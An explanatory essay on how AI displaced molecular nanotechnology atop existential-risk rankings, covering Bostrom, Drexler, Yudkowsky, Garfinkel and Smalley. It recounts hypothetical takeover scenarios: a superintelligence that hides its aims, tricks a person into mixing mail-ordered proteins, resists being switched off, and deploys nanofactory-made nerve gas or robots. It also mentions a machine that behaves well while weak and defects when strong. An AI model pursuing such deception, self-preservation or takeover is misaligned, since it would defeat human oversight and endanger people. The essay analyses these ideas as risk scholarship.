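# Why AI overtook nanotechnology among existential risks: deep learning's advances and molecular manufacturing's stall

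## Molecular manufacturing, machine intelligence and the ranking of existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise become. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), listed ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct. It put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology (machines the size of molecules that could build things and copy themselves) first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. By 2016 AI was the leading concern among people who study such risks, and nanotechnology had nearly dropped out of the ranking. In Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review for a grant-making organisation, Nick Beckstead judged that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". One possible cause of the change is that computers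 learned to do things they had never done between 2012 and 2016, while nobody built a molecular assembler. Another is that some writers already had reasons for putting AI first before any of that happened.

### Existential risks and why people rank them

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons could kill tens of millions without being an existential risk, because humanity could recover. A world government that permanently halted development would qualify even if nobody died.

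Existential risk, as Bostrom used the term, depends on subjective probability. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. A risk in this sense can grow or shrink when people learn something from an experiment or a good argument, even if nothing in the outside world changes.

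Researchers rank existential risks partly because nobody can learn from an extinction by trial and error, so they have to choose what to work on beforehand. Another reason is the number of future lives at stake. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth. Expected value is the size of a stake multiplied by the change in its probability, so on Sagan's figure, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts this reasoning, and has limited money and few researchers, has a strong reason to work out which danger to tackle first.

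Many people reject this argument. The philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people, and on that view the trillions who might be born later carry no weight. Other critics think that such enormous products discredit the method. A weaker case for ranking remains despite these objections, because an extinction in this century would kill everyone now alive.

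A ranking of risks by priority can differ from a ranking by probability. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, ranks causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Beard and Torres report that many of its members put the control of AI first on those grounds, and not necessarily because they thought AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Bostrom's list ranked risks roughly by probability, and he offered it more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Much of the evidence for 2016, however, concerns where attention and money went.

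### From assemblers to nanofactories

In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers, the engineer K. Eric Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers at once; even a single transistor of the time held trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. As evidence that this was possible, Drexler pointed to living cells, which already contain programmable machines a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. These are ribosomes, which make proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA and linking amino acids in the order they specify. In his account, engineers would learn to design proteins, use protein machines to make better machines out of tougher materials, and repeat the process.

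The eventual goal was the assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, quote Drexler's description of a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside that build replicas of the whole device. It might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. The idea was economically interesting because the device could copy itself. One assembler alone could make next to nothing, but thirty doublings would turn it into more than a billion.

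Drexler (1992) made the technical case six years later in *Nanosystems*, a book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It worked through the physics of mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine guides the reacting molecules. An arm would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules move around in a liquid until the right ones happen to collide, and the chemist influences this only indirectly. Molecular manufacturing, also known as atomically precise manufacturing (APM), means building large objects through great numbers of mechanosynthesis steps.

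The obvious worry is heat, because thermal motion can make an arm put its molecule in the wrong place. If the arm behaves like a spring, the typical error is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives an error of about 0.02 nanometres. An arm a hundred times less stiff has an error of 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Drexler therefore gave a whole chapter to positional uncertainty and wanted to build with stiff, diamond-like materials. He set ambitious targets of placement to about 0.1 nanometres, more than a million operations per second for each device, and a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

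*The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, an account by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes a move from swarms of microscopic assemblers to the nanofactory, a desktop apparatus the size of a microwave oven. A nanofactory would take in industrial chemicals, which machines fixed in place would make into small parts, and larger machines would join the parts into products. Unlike the assembler Drexler first described, no single device inside a nanofactory could copy itself, although a whole nanofactory could make the parts for another one. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" able to build every possible object.

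Foresight says it made the change because free-roaming replicators turned out to be far from the most efficient design, and because the disasters people imagined for them put scientists off the whole subject. But according to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by one of Foresight's own people, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said at a dinner that the move was largely political, and that the world would still need self-replicating machines as a defence against malicious ones.

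Grey goo is the famous name for an imagined disaster in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. In 1986 Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He later held that this could not happen by accident and that somebody would have to design it. Bostrom also thought accidents were the smaller worry, because engineers could make replicators depend on a rare chemical, keep them in sealed containers, or build them so that almost any mutation would disable them. None of these precautions helps against someone who wants the replicators to escape, so he ranked deliberate release first and accidental release sixth.

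The less dramatic fear is cheap mass production of weapons, which does not require free-roaming replicators. One of the targets in *Nanosystems* is a production system that doubles its capital in under 10,000 seconds. At that pace, one factory becomes about 400 in a day and about 160,000 in two, given enough power and raw material. A small state or a terrorist group with one nanofactory might then make drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, in quantities that now require an industrial economy. Bostrom also expected destructive devices to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, which would leave the world vulnerable until the defence was ready. He noted that two rivals with the technology would each have reason to arm quickly and strike first.

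All this concerns only a small part of what scientists now call nanotechnology. The term also covers carbon nanotubes and much ordinary materials research at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres, and Open Philanthropy knew of no argument that this other work could cause a global catastrophe.

### What machine intelligence meant, and how machines came to learn

These writers defined machine intelligence by what it could do, and rarely as a particular kind of program. Drexler was interested in machines that would automate science and engineering design, and left open whether they could be conscious. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In his example of how it might go wrong, a machine's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to do so.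 The danger in this example comes from combining great ability with a badly chosen goal, however the machine works inside. Open Philanthropy later preferred the term transformative AI, for AI that brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition is based on effects on the world, a system could meet it without being superhuman at everything.

Early writers often treated the two technologies together. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined engineers using molecular machinery to build intelligent machines out of trillions of tiny processors. Conversely, Bostrom expected superintelligence to greatly speed up progress in nanotechnology.

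The AI that arrived came from neural networks. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next units. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process millions of times. Deep learning applies this procedure to networks with many layers. Such a network can learn to recognise cats without anyone writing down a rule for what a cat looks like.

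Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of right answers. The system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that tend to earn rewards. Games suit this method well because they already keep score. Whoever sets the reward has to define success in numbers, and a mistake there somewhat resembles Bostrom's badly chosen goal. The results from 2012 to 2016 that people usually cite, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, on Atari video games and at the board game Go, came from deep learning, reinforcement learning or both.

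### Splitting a risk into two factors

A catastrophe from a technology needs the technology to exist first. The risk therefore splits into two parts:

**risk by a date = arrival probability × chance of catastrophe given arrival**

Arrival probability is the chance that the technology exists by the date in question. The other factor is the chance that, once it does exist, it brings about an existential catastrophe by the same date. Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that both technologies start with a 20% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe after that. Each then carries a 2% risk. There are at least two ways for them to part company:

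| Invented figures | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% × 10% = 2% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| Only arrival changes | 50% × 10% = 5% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
| Only danger after arrival changes | 20% × 25% = 5% | 20% × 2.5% = 0.5% |

Either way, AI ends up ten times as risky as nanotechnology. The final ranking does not show which factor changed, so the 2016 ranking alone is not enough to determine why it differs from the 2002 ranking.

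Laboratory results are mainly evidence about whether and when a technology will arrive. A network that beats earlier programs at recognising images makes capable AI look nearer, but it is rather weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do to people. Theory mainly addresses the danger, such as what goals a machine might have or whether defence can keep up with attack. There are exceptions to both. Drexler's calculations were theoretical but concerned whether molecular manufacturing could exist at all, and an experiment in which a trained system earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted is a laboratory result about danger. The two technologies are also not independent, because if superintelligence came first and then designed the nanotechnology, a disaster involving nanobots would probably be classified as an AI disaster.

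### Telling the two explanations apart

If technical results drove the change in ranking, AI should have risen after 2012, and the people who moved it up should cite what the new systems could do. Nanotechnology should have fallen gradually, because the failure of assemblers to appear has no single date and each year without one slightly lowers the estimated risk.

If arguments caused AI to overtake nanotechnology, AI's rise should start well before 2012, in texts that cite few or no experimental results and reason instead about goals, control, and which technology should come first. Bostrom made such an argument in 2002, in the same paper that ranked nanotechnology first among existential risks. He held that superintelligence should precede nanotechnology because it could reduce nanotechnology's risks, but nanotechnology could not reduce the risks of superintelligence.

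Nanotechnology's fall in the ranking and AI's rise may also have happened at different times. In the first version of *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page in his online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi expected molecule-sized machines to transform the world. In March 2004 he added that he had stopped believing this at some point in the previous ten years. His doubts prove little about anyone else's, but they cannot have been caused by deep learning's advances, which came later.

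A mixed pattern is also possible. Arguments can be in print for years and persuade few people until a striking result makes them easier to believe. In that case, the texts that ranked AI first would date from before 2012, and most of the money and new recruits would have come after.

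## Written arguments for putting AI first, 1986 to 2014

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Besides runaway replicators, he worried a good deal about governments that had thinking machines. He argued that even a brutal state has always needed its people as workers and soldiers, and so has had some reason to keep them alive. A state with capable AI and assembler-built robots would no longer need them and could discard them. He also expected each technology to speed up the other.

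Drexler did not say which threat was greater. Most of his book is about assemblers, and he had little evidence about machine intelligence. His main example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had won a national war-game tournament in the early 1980s with fleets that human players found bizarre. Eurisko was still a leading example at the end of the 1990s, when a few writers began to argue that AI had to be developed before nanotechnology.

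### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, put AI ahead of nanotechnology when he was seventeen. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, an email of November 1996, he told someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that technologies for enhancing intelligence were "far more powerful". *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post about his early mistakes, describes the same change of mind. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, but in 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine clever enough to improve its own design becomes cleverer still and repeats the process. He decided at once to spend his life on bringing one about, because nanotechnology "would only be a tool brought forth of intelligence".

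In 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think AI was dangerous. By his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he came to the idea of extinction through an argument in 1997 or 1998 about whether it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. Some of his fellow enthusiasts talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had been beating defence since 1945, and that people could not even secure computer networks in which they could observe every bit. During the argument he noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. He concluded that humanity should build AI at full speed to have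 it before nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a programme based on this conclusion. He defined the Singularity as the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He called AI the best candidate for creating one and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wrote: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He proposed writing a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself. His best existing example was Eurisko.

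Yudkowsky based the plan on guesses about when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and nothing else intervened. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, and expected AI around 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) around 2040. But he thought AI was relatively easy to accelerate, so a determined effort might finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up.

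Laboratory news influenced these guesses, and in 1999 it favoured nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had previously put the even-odds date at 2012, but he moved it earlier after a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments. He mentioned the scanning tunnelling microscope, with which researchers had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms, and the first chemical bonds made by mechanical manipulation. These experiments were part of the reason he put nanotechnology first on his list of dangers. He had no comparable news about AI, and his case for it as the remedy rested on reasoning about what a self-improving program would do.

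He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. Some people might survive on space stations, and somebody could design a seed AI in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he wrote that "I don't think we can afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity humanity got.

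Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Ben Garfinkel, who examines Yudkowsky's forecasts critically in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), believes that fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding it. In *Raised in Technophilia*, however, Yudkowsky says that he had already been planning to rush ahead with AI, and that nanotechnology only gave him a different reason for doing so. He wrote these recollections as lessons about bad reasoning, and they may be neater than the events were, but the 1996 email and the 1999 plan support their main points.

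### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom's paper came out of the same small world. He presented an early version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, and the people he thanked for comments include Robert Freitas, a designer of self-replicating machines, and Mike Treder, who later co-wrote a well-known chapter on the risks of nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on Foresight's website, he told readers that the destructive uses of nanotechnology received "particular attention". He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and listed them as follows:

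1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity, without knowing it, is living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident in a particle accelerator
9. Naturally occurring disease
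10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom gave no figures for this tentative ordering, so it is unclear how much more dangerous he thought nanotechnology was than superintelligence. He thought it would be misguided to put existential risk as a whole below 25%.

The list also covers only bangs, or sudden extinctions. Bostrom had a separate category, "shrieks", for futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a sliver of what was possible. Superintelligence matters much more in shrieks. His examples include a superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals, an uploaded mind that improves itself until nobody can resist it, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its values on everyone. He thought shrieks had substantial probability. Nanotechnology ranked first only among causes of sudden extinction, and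 a reader who added up all the scenarios involving machine intelligence might have ranked the existential risks differently.

It is hard to know how much the audience affected the ranking. A speaker would naturally dwell on nanotechnology when talking to its enthusiasts, but Bostrom also told them that another technology should come before theirs.

### The sequencing argument

The argument is part of a policy Bostrom called differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He doubted that bans would work, because some country or company will probably develop any technology that is commercially valuable and needs no rare materials or large plants. With self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people might still have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive.

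Nick Bostrom reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, so facing them early would not add a danger it could otherwise avoid. A superintelligence that turned out well could then help with other dangers. It could advice on policy, and it would speed up work on nanotechnology so much that the gap between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence would be short. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The main exception is if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of programming a machine, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

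Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that humanity may avoid the nanotechnology risk altogether if superintelligence comes first, but must survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence if nanotechnology comes first.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if people have to manage it by themselves, and that superintelligence carries a 30% risk whenever it arrives. Suppose also that a superintelligence that turns out well reduces the nanotechnology risk to 2%. Humanity has to get through both, so the chances of survival multiply:

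| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
| Superintelligence first | 0.70 × 0.98 | 68.6% |
| Superintelligence first, but hurried (45% risk) | 0.55 × 0.98 | 53.9% |

In the first two rows, the chance of survival is 12.6 percentage points higher with superintelligence first. The 0.70 appears in both rows, so the size of the superintelligence risk doesn't affect which order is better. Even with a 90% risk from superintelligence, the chance of survival would be 9.8% with superintelligence first and 8% with nanotechnology first. The sequencing argument therefore gives no reason to think that AI is the greater danger. It is about which technology to build first, so Bostrom could consistently put nanotechnology at the top of his list of risks and still argue for building superintelligence first.

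This argument works only if superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it comes before or after nanotechnology, and hurrying may well make it more dangerous. In the third row, people rush to beat nanotechnology, take less care over the machine's goals, and raise the risk from 30% to 45%, which leaves them worse off than if nanotechnology had come first. With these figures, rushing stops being worthwhile once it adds nearly 13 percentage points of risk. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but said little about what to do when care and speed conflict.

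Developing nanotechnology first could instead increase the risk from superintelligence, because molecular manufacturing might give everyone computers powerful enough to produce one by brute force, without understanding it. Yudkowsky's fallback plan was a version of this approach. If the superintelligence risk rose to 40%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would fall to 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%, and some hurry to develop superintelligence would make sense again.

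The argument also assumes that nanotechnology is coming. If molecular manufacturing has only a 25% chance of ever existing, the nanotechnology risk falls from 20% to 5%, and the risk that remains when superintelligence comes first falls from 2% to 0.5%. Survival is then 66.5% with nanotechnology first and about 69.7% with superintelligence first, so hurrying does more harm than good if it adds more than about 3 points to the AI risk. Doubts about molecular manufacturing therefore weaken the case for hurrying towards AI, but they also leave AI as much the larger risk. A person who came to have such doubts could keep AI at the top of the agenda while changing the advice from "build it quickly" to "be careful".

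### Yudkowsky's change of mind and the chapters of 2008

In 1997 Yudkowsky expected any superintelligence to behave morally, which in effect put the risk from superintelligence near zero and removed any safety reason for delay. He gave up this belief in stages. By 2001 he had written a long work on "Friendly AI", about how to give a machine good goals, which Bostrom cited in 2002 to support the entry on badly programmed superintelligence. At the time, though, Yudkowsky still regarded friendliness more or less as a contingency plan in case his view of morality was wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the real turn to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would actually have done.

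Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger of AI in 2002 by rethinking his own designs, ten years before deep learning's first famous success. No experiment prompted the change. Neural networks were out of fashion, and nobody had a system whose behaviour could have alarmed him. His change of mind also affected the institute he had founded to work on AI, which from then on existed increasingly because of the danger.

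*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, has a chapter on each technology. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote the nanotechnology chapter, and Yudkowsky wrote the one on AI. Respondents to an informal survey at an Oxford conference that year also rated the two risks about equally.

Phoenix and Treder confined their concern to molecular manufacturing, as Open Philanthropy later did. They discussed economic disruption, oppressive world government, environmental damage, destructive replicators and an arms race in cheap weapons that might lead to war. Most of these dangers would arise only if someone used the technology harmfully or governments handled it badly, so treaties, inspections and sensible administration look like the right kind of remedy, even if they would be difficult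 to arrange.

Yudkowsky's chapter warned that people who build a powerful AI with good intentions may give it a different goal from the one they think they have given it. If designers train a machine to make people happy by rewarding it when it sees smiles, then while the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligence might get more reward by filling the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. Nobody in this example wants a catastrophe, and a treaty between hostile states would not prevent it.

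Yudkowsky used an old story about neural networks to illustrate how a machine can learn the wrong goal. The United States Army is supposed to have trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work well until somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but it was the closest thing in his chapter to a laboratory result on the problem. Phoenix and Treder had little more evidence, since they had theoretical designs but no working assembler.

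The chapters also differ on which technology leads to the other. Phoenix and Treder listed radically enhanced intelligence among the risks that might follow from molecular manufacturing. In Yudkowsky's chapter, AI comes first and then obtains nanotechnology. He imagined a machine that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and finds one person it can pay or trick into mixing the delivered proteins. These assemble into a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one. He thought the whole process might take about a week.

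Five years later, Bostrom had still not separated the two technologies in print. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he wrote that there appear to be significant existential risks in advanced forms of "biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, and machine intelligence", but he did not rank them. The sentence is only an example in an introduction, but it suggests that grouping these technologies still came naturally to him shortly before he published a book about machine intelligence.

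### *Superintelligence* and the absorption of nanotechnology risk

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, about two years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. Deep learning plays almost no part in the book's argument, which suggests that the breakthrough was not what persuaded him to put AI first. The opening chapter reviews the history of AI, including its cycles of hype and disappointment, and contains a table of how well programs played various games, but he drew no strong conclusion about timing from either.

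In *Superintelligence*, the most influential book on the dangers of AI, Bostrom underestimated how quickly AI would progress at the board game Go. The best programs in 2012 played at the level of a very strong amateur and were gaining about one rank a year. Bostrom wrote that, at this rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. A program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, less than two years after the book came out. Bostrom's concern about AI can therefore hardly have depended on expecting rapid progress at Go.

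Nick Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* (2014) has three main parts. The first is that an AI which reached roughly human ability might soon improve far beyond it, and might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. The third is that most final goals give a machine the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will do better if nobody switches it off and if it controls more energy and matter, and so will a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. Either machine could therefore have reason to harm people, who might interfere with it and whose bodies contain atoms it could use.

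A reader in 2002 could have followed the argument of *Superintelligence*. Most of its ideas had existed for years. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom had already used the paperclip example and suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. The book presented these ideas at greater length, with more care and better organisation.

In Bostrom's book, molecular manufacturing appears mainly as a tool that a superintelligence would use. Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's scenario about mail-ordered DNA. He also sketched a takeover in which the machine prepares in secret and then, at a time it chooses, has tiny factories all over the Earth's surface produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out people. This is essentially the same disaster as the one at the top of his 2002 list, the deliberate use of nanobots to destroy humanity, with a machine in place of the terrorist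 or rogue state.

Bostrom had been close to this idea since 2003, when he predicted that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people could then foresee, and listed the uses of "mature molecular manufacturing" among the results. Yudkowsky had come even closer in 1996, when he decided that nanotechnology would be a tool of intelligence.

This affects a ranking considerably, because writers who expect superintelligence to arrive first count nearly every nanotechnological catastrophe as an AI catastrophe. In the invented figures above, the total risk with superintelligence first is 31.4%, of which superintelligence accounts for 30 points and separate nanotechnology disasters for 1.4. The nanotechnology category then includes only cases in which people develop the technology without much help from AI and before AI overtakes them. Writers can therefore move the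 same imagined event from nanotechnology to AI without any new laboratory results.

Whether molecular manufacturing is possible still matters to the argument about AI. If assemblers are impossible, a superintelligence cannot build them either, and it loses its fastest means of taking over. Some versions of the argument relied heavily on nanotechnology. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, as Garfinkel recounts it, Yudkowsky suggested that once an AI had developed the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Bostrom relied on it less. He thought that a superintelligence could probably devise better ways of killing than any he described, and that it could also manipulate people, break into computers or use engineered diseases. If a chemist persuaded him that nanofactories cannot work, he would have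 to drop nanotechnology from his list of risks, but he would lose only one example from his case about AI.

By 2014 Bostrom had also moved away from wanting superintelligence "as soon as possible". He still thought it better for superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, other things being equal, but he gave much more weight to the time researchers would need to work out how to control it. The argument fails in the 45% case because of this need for time.

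### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was one of the more persistent critics of these arguments. In a 2018 talk, he asked how sure anyone could be about the case for prioritising AI, and he developed his doubts in a long interview in 2020. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought that people had examined the classic arguments too little, given the millions of dollars and the many career changes they had motivated. He still supported expanding the field and believed that working on AI was among the best ways to affect the long-term future.

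He mainly criticised the idea that AI would arrive in a sudden jump, which Yudkowsky liked to describe as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program on modest computers, and the program rewrites itself until it is far beyond everyone. Until then AI has had little effect on the world, so nobody has had much practice in controlling it. Much of the rest of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the sudden jump. If AI improves gradually and many organisations have similar systems, engineers can find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones, and no single machine easily gains a decisive advantage.

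Garfinkel thought the support for the jump was weak. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a fairly small change in brain architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees, who do no science. Garfinkel did not think this came close to justifying a prediction that a small program would transform the economy within days. Hanson had argued in 2008 that computing power and accumulated content would matter more than clever insights. Garfinkel thought the following decade fitted Hanson's side better, because progress used huge amounts of computing power and data.

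He also doubted the reasoning about goals. Perhaps most of the goals a machine could conceivably have would be bad for people, but engineers do not pick goals at random, so this is weak evidence of what a particular process of training and testing will produce. In the stories about paperclips and smiles, somebody builds a hugely capable machine and then gives it a goal in a careless sentence. In practice, developers shape a system's abilities and goals together, and a system that badly misunderstands its task is often useless.

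Defenders of the classic arguments reply that Garfinkel has made the premise more extreme than it needs to be. They say the argument does not need AI to go from human-level to vastly superhuman in a week, because a transition that took a year, or perhaps several, would still leave too little time to correct a serious mistake. Garfinkel answered that the explosion is central to the original texts. *Superintelligence* devotes two chapters to a fast takeoff and the advantage it might bring before it discusses goals. Both points seem right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did build on a very rapid rise, and a weaker version of the argument can do without the most rapid one, but its defenders then need to explain more fully why people would fail to notice and fix the problem along the way.

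The reply about goals is that training does not ensure that a system has the goals its designers intended. It can do well on every test because it has those goals or because doing well serves some other goal, and the designers may be unable to tell which. Bostrom had made this point in 2014 with the example of a machine that behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong. This partly answers Garfinkel's objection, since such a system would be both useful and dangerous. It does not show how likely such systems are, and the writers of 2014 had almost no experiments from which to estimate that.

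In his 2022 post, Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky had once held a very similar view about nanotechnology, expecting a transformative version "no later than 2010" and human extinction as the default result. Garfinkel's critics objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time and had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel acknowledged Yudkowsky's age and said he had chosen his examples selectively, but he still thought the case informative because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and had planned his working life around it.

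The AI forecast of those years failed in the same way. Garfinkel notes that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither the assemblers nor the AI had arrived by then, but only nanotechnology had slipped down the lists of risks kept by Yudkowsky and the people around him. Missed forecasts alone therefore don't explain the change. The case for worrying about AI did not depend on a date, and it had come to include the main reason for worrying about nanotechnology.

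## The dispute over whether molecular assemblers are possible, 2001 to 2006

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, tried to persuade the public that molecular assemblers cannot work. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms. If he was right, molecular manufacturing would never arrive, and there was no need to rank its dangers.

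Smalley was at first an admirer of Drexler, and credited *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, with starting his own work in nanotechnology. By 2000 he was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a new US government research programme, and he worried that Drexler's warnings might harm it. Fear of nanotechnology was spreading, and in April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of new technologies. Smalley told a reporter that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the research. Drexler's supporters often pointed to his wish to protect the research as a motive, which is a reason to read his arguments closely but does not make them wrong.

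### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, that people would "never" see Drexler's robots. He imagined an assembler that places up to a billion atoms a second. Even at that speed, one device would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon, so it would have to copy itself before it could make anything useful.

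The electrons that bond two atoms also respond to the position and identity of every other nearby atom, so a robot arm that inserts one atom disturbs its neighbours. Smalley concluded that the robot would have to control each neighbour with an extra arm. But the region is only about a nanometre across, and the fingers on those arms are themselves made of atoms, so there is no room for them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom will bond to the finger that carries it and often will not come off in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental and wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

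Smalley had used both phrases four years earlier, when David Pescovitz interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Times* in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997). He said then that about 10 to 20 atoms take a critical part in a reaction and each can move in three directions, so a machine may have to control as many as 60 separate motions. But he thought this could be done with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) at the end of the finger. In 1997 he doubted the simplest picture of an assembler, but in 2001 he cited the same problems and reached a much harsher verdict.

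Enthusiasts were unimpressed. Hal Finney (2001) copied long passages of the article into an email headed *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* and remarked that it contained nothing new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler and seven co-authors published a rebuttal the same year, and in April 2003 Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. He mainly argued that no proposed assembler has or needs "Smalley fingers." He had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, whose atoms are bonded together. A machine that controls a molecule's position and orientation therefore already controls most of what Smalley thought required extra fingers.

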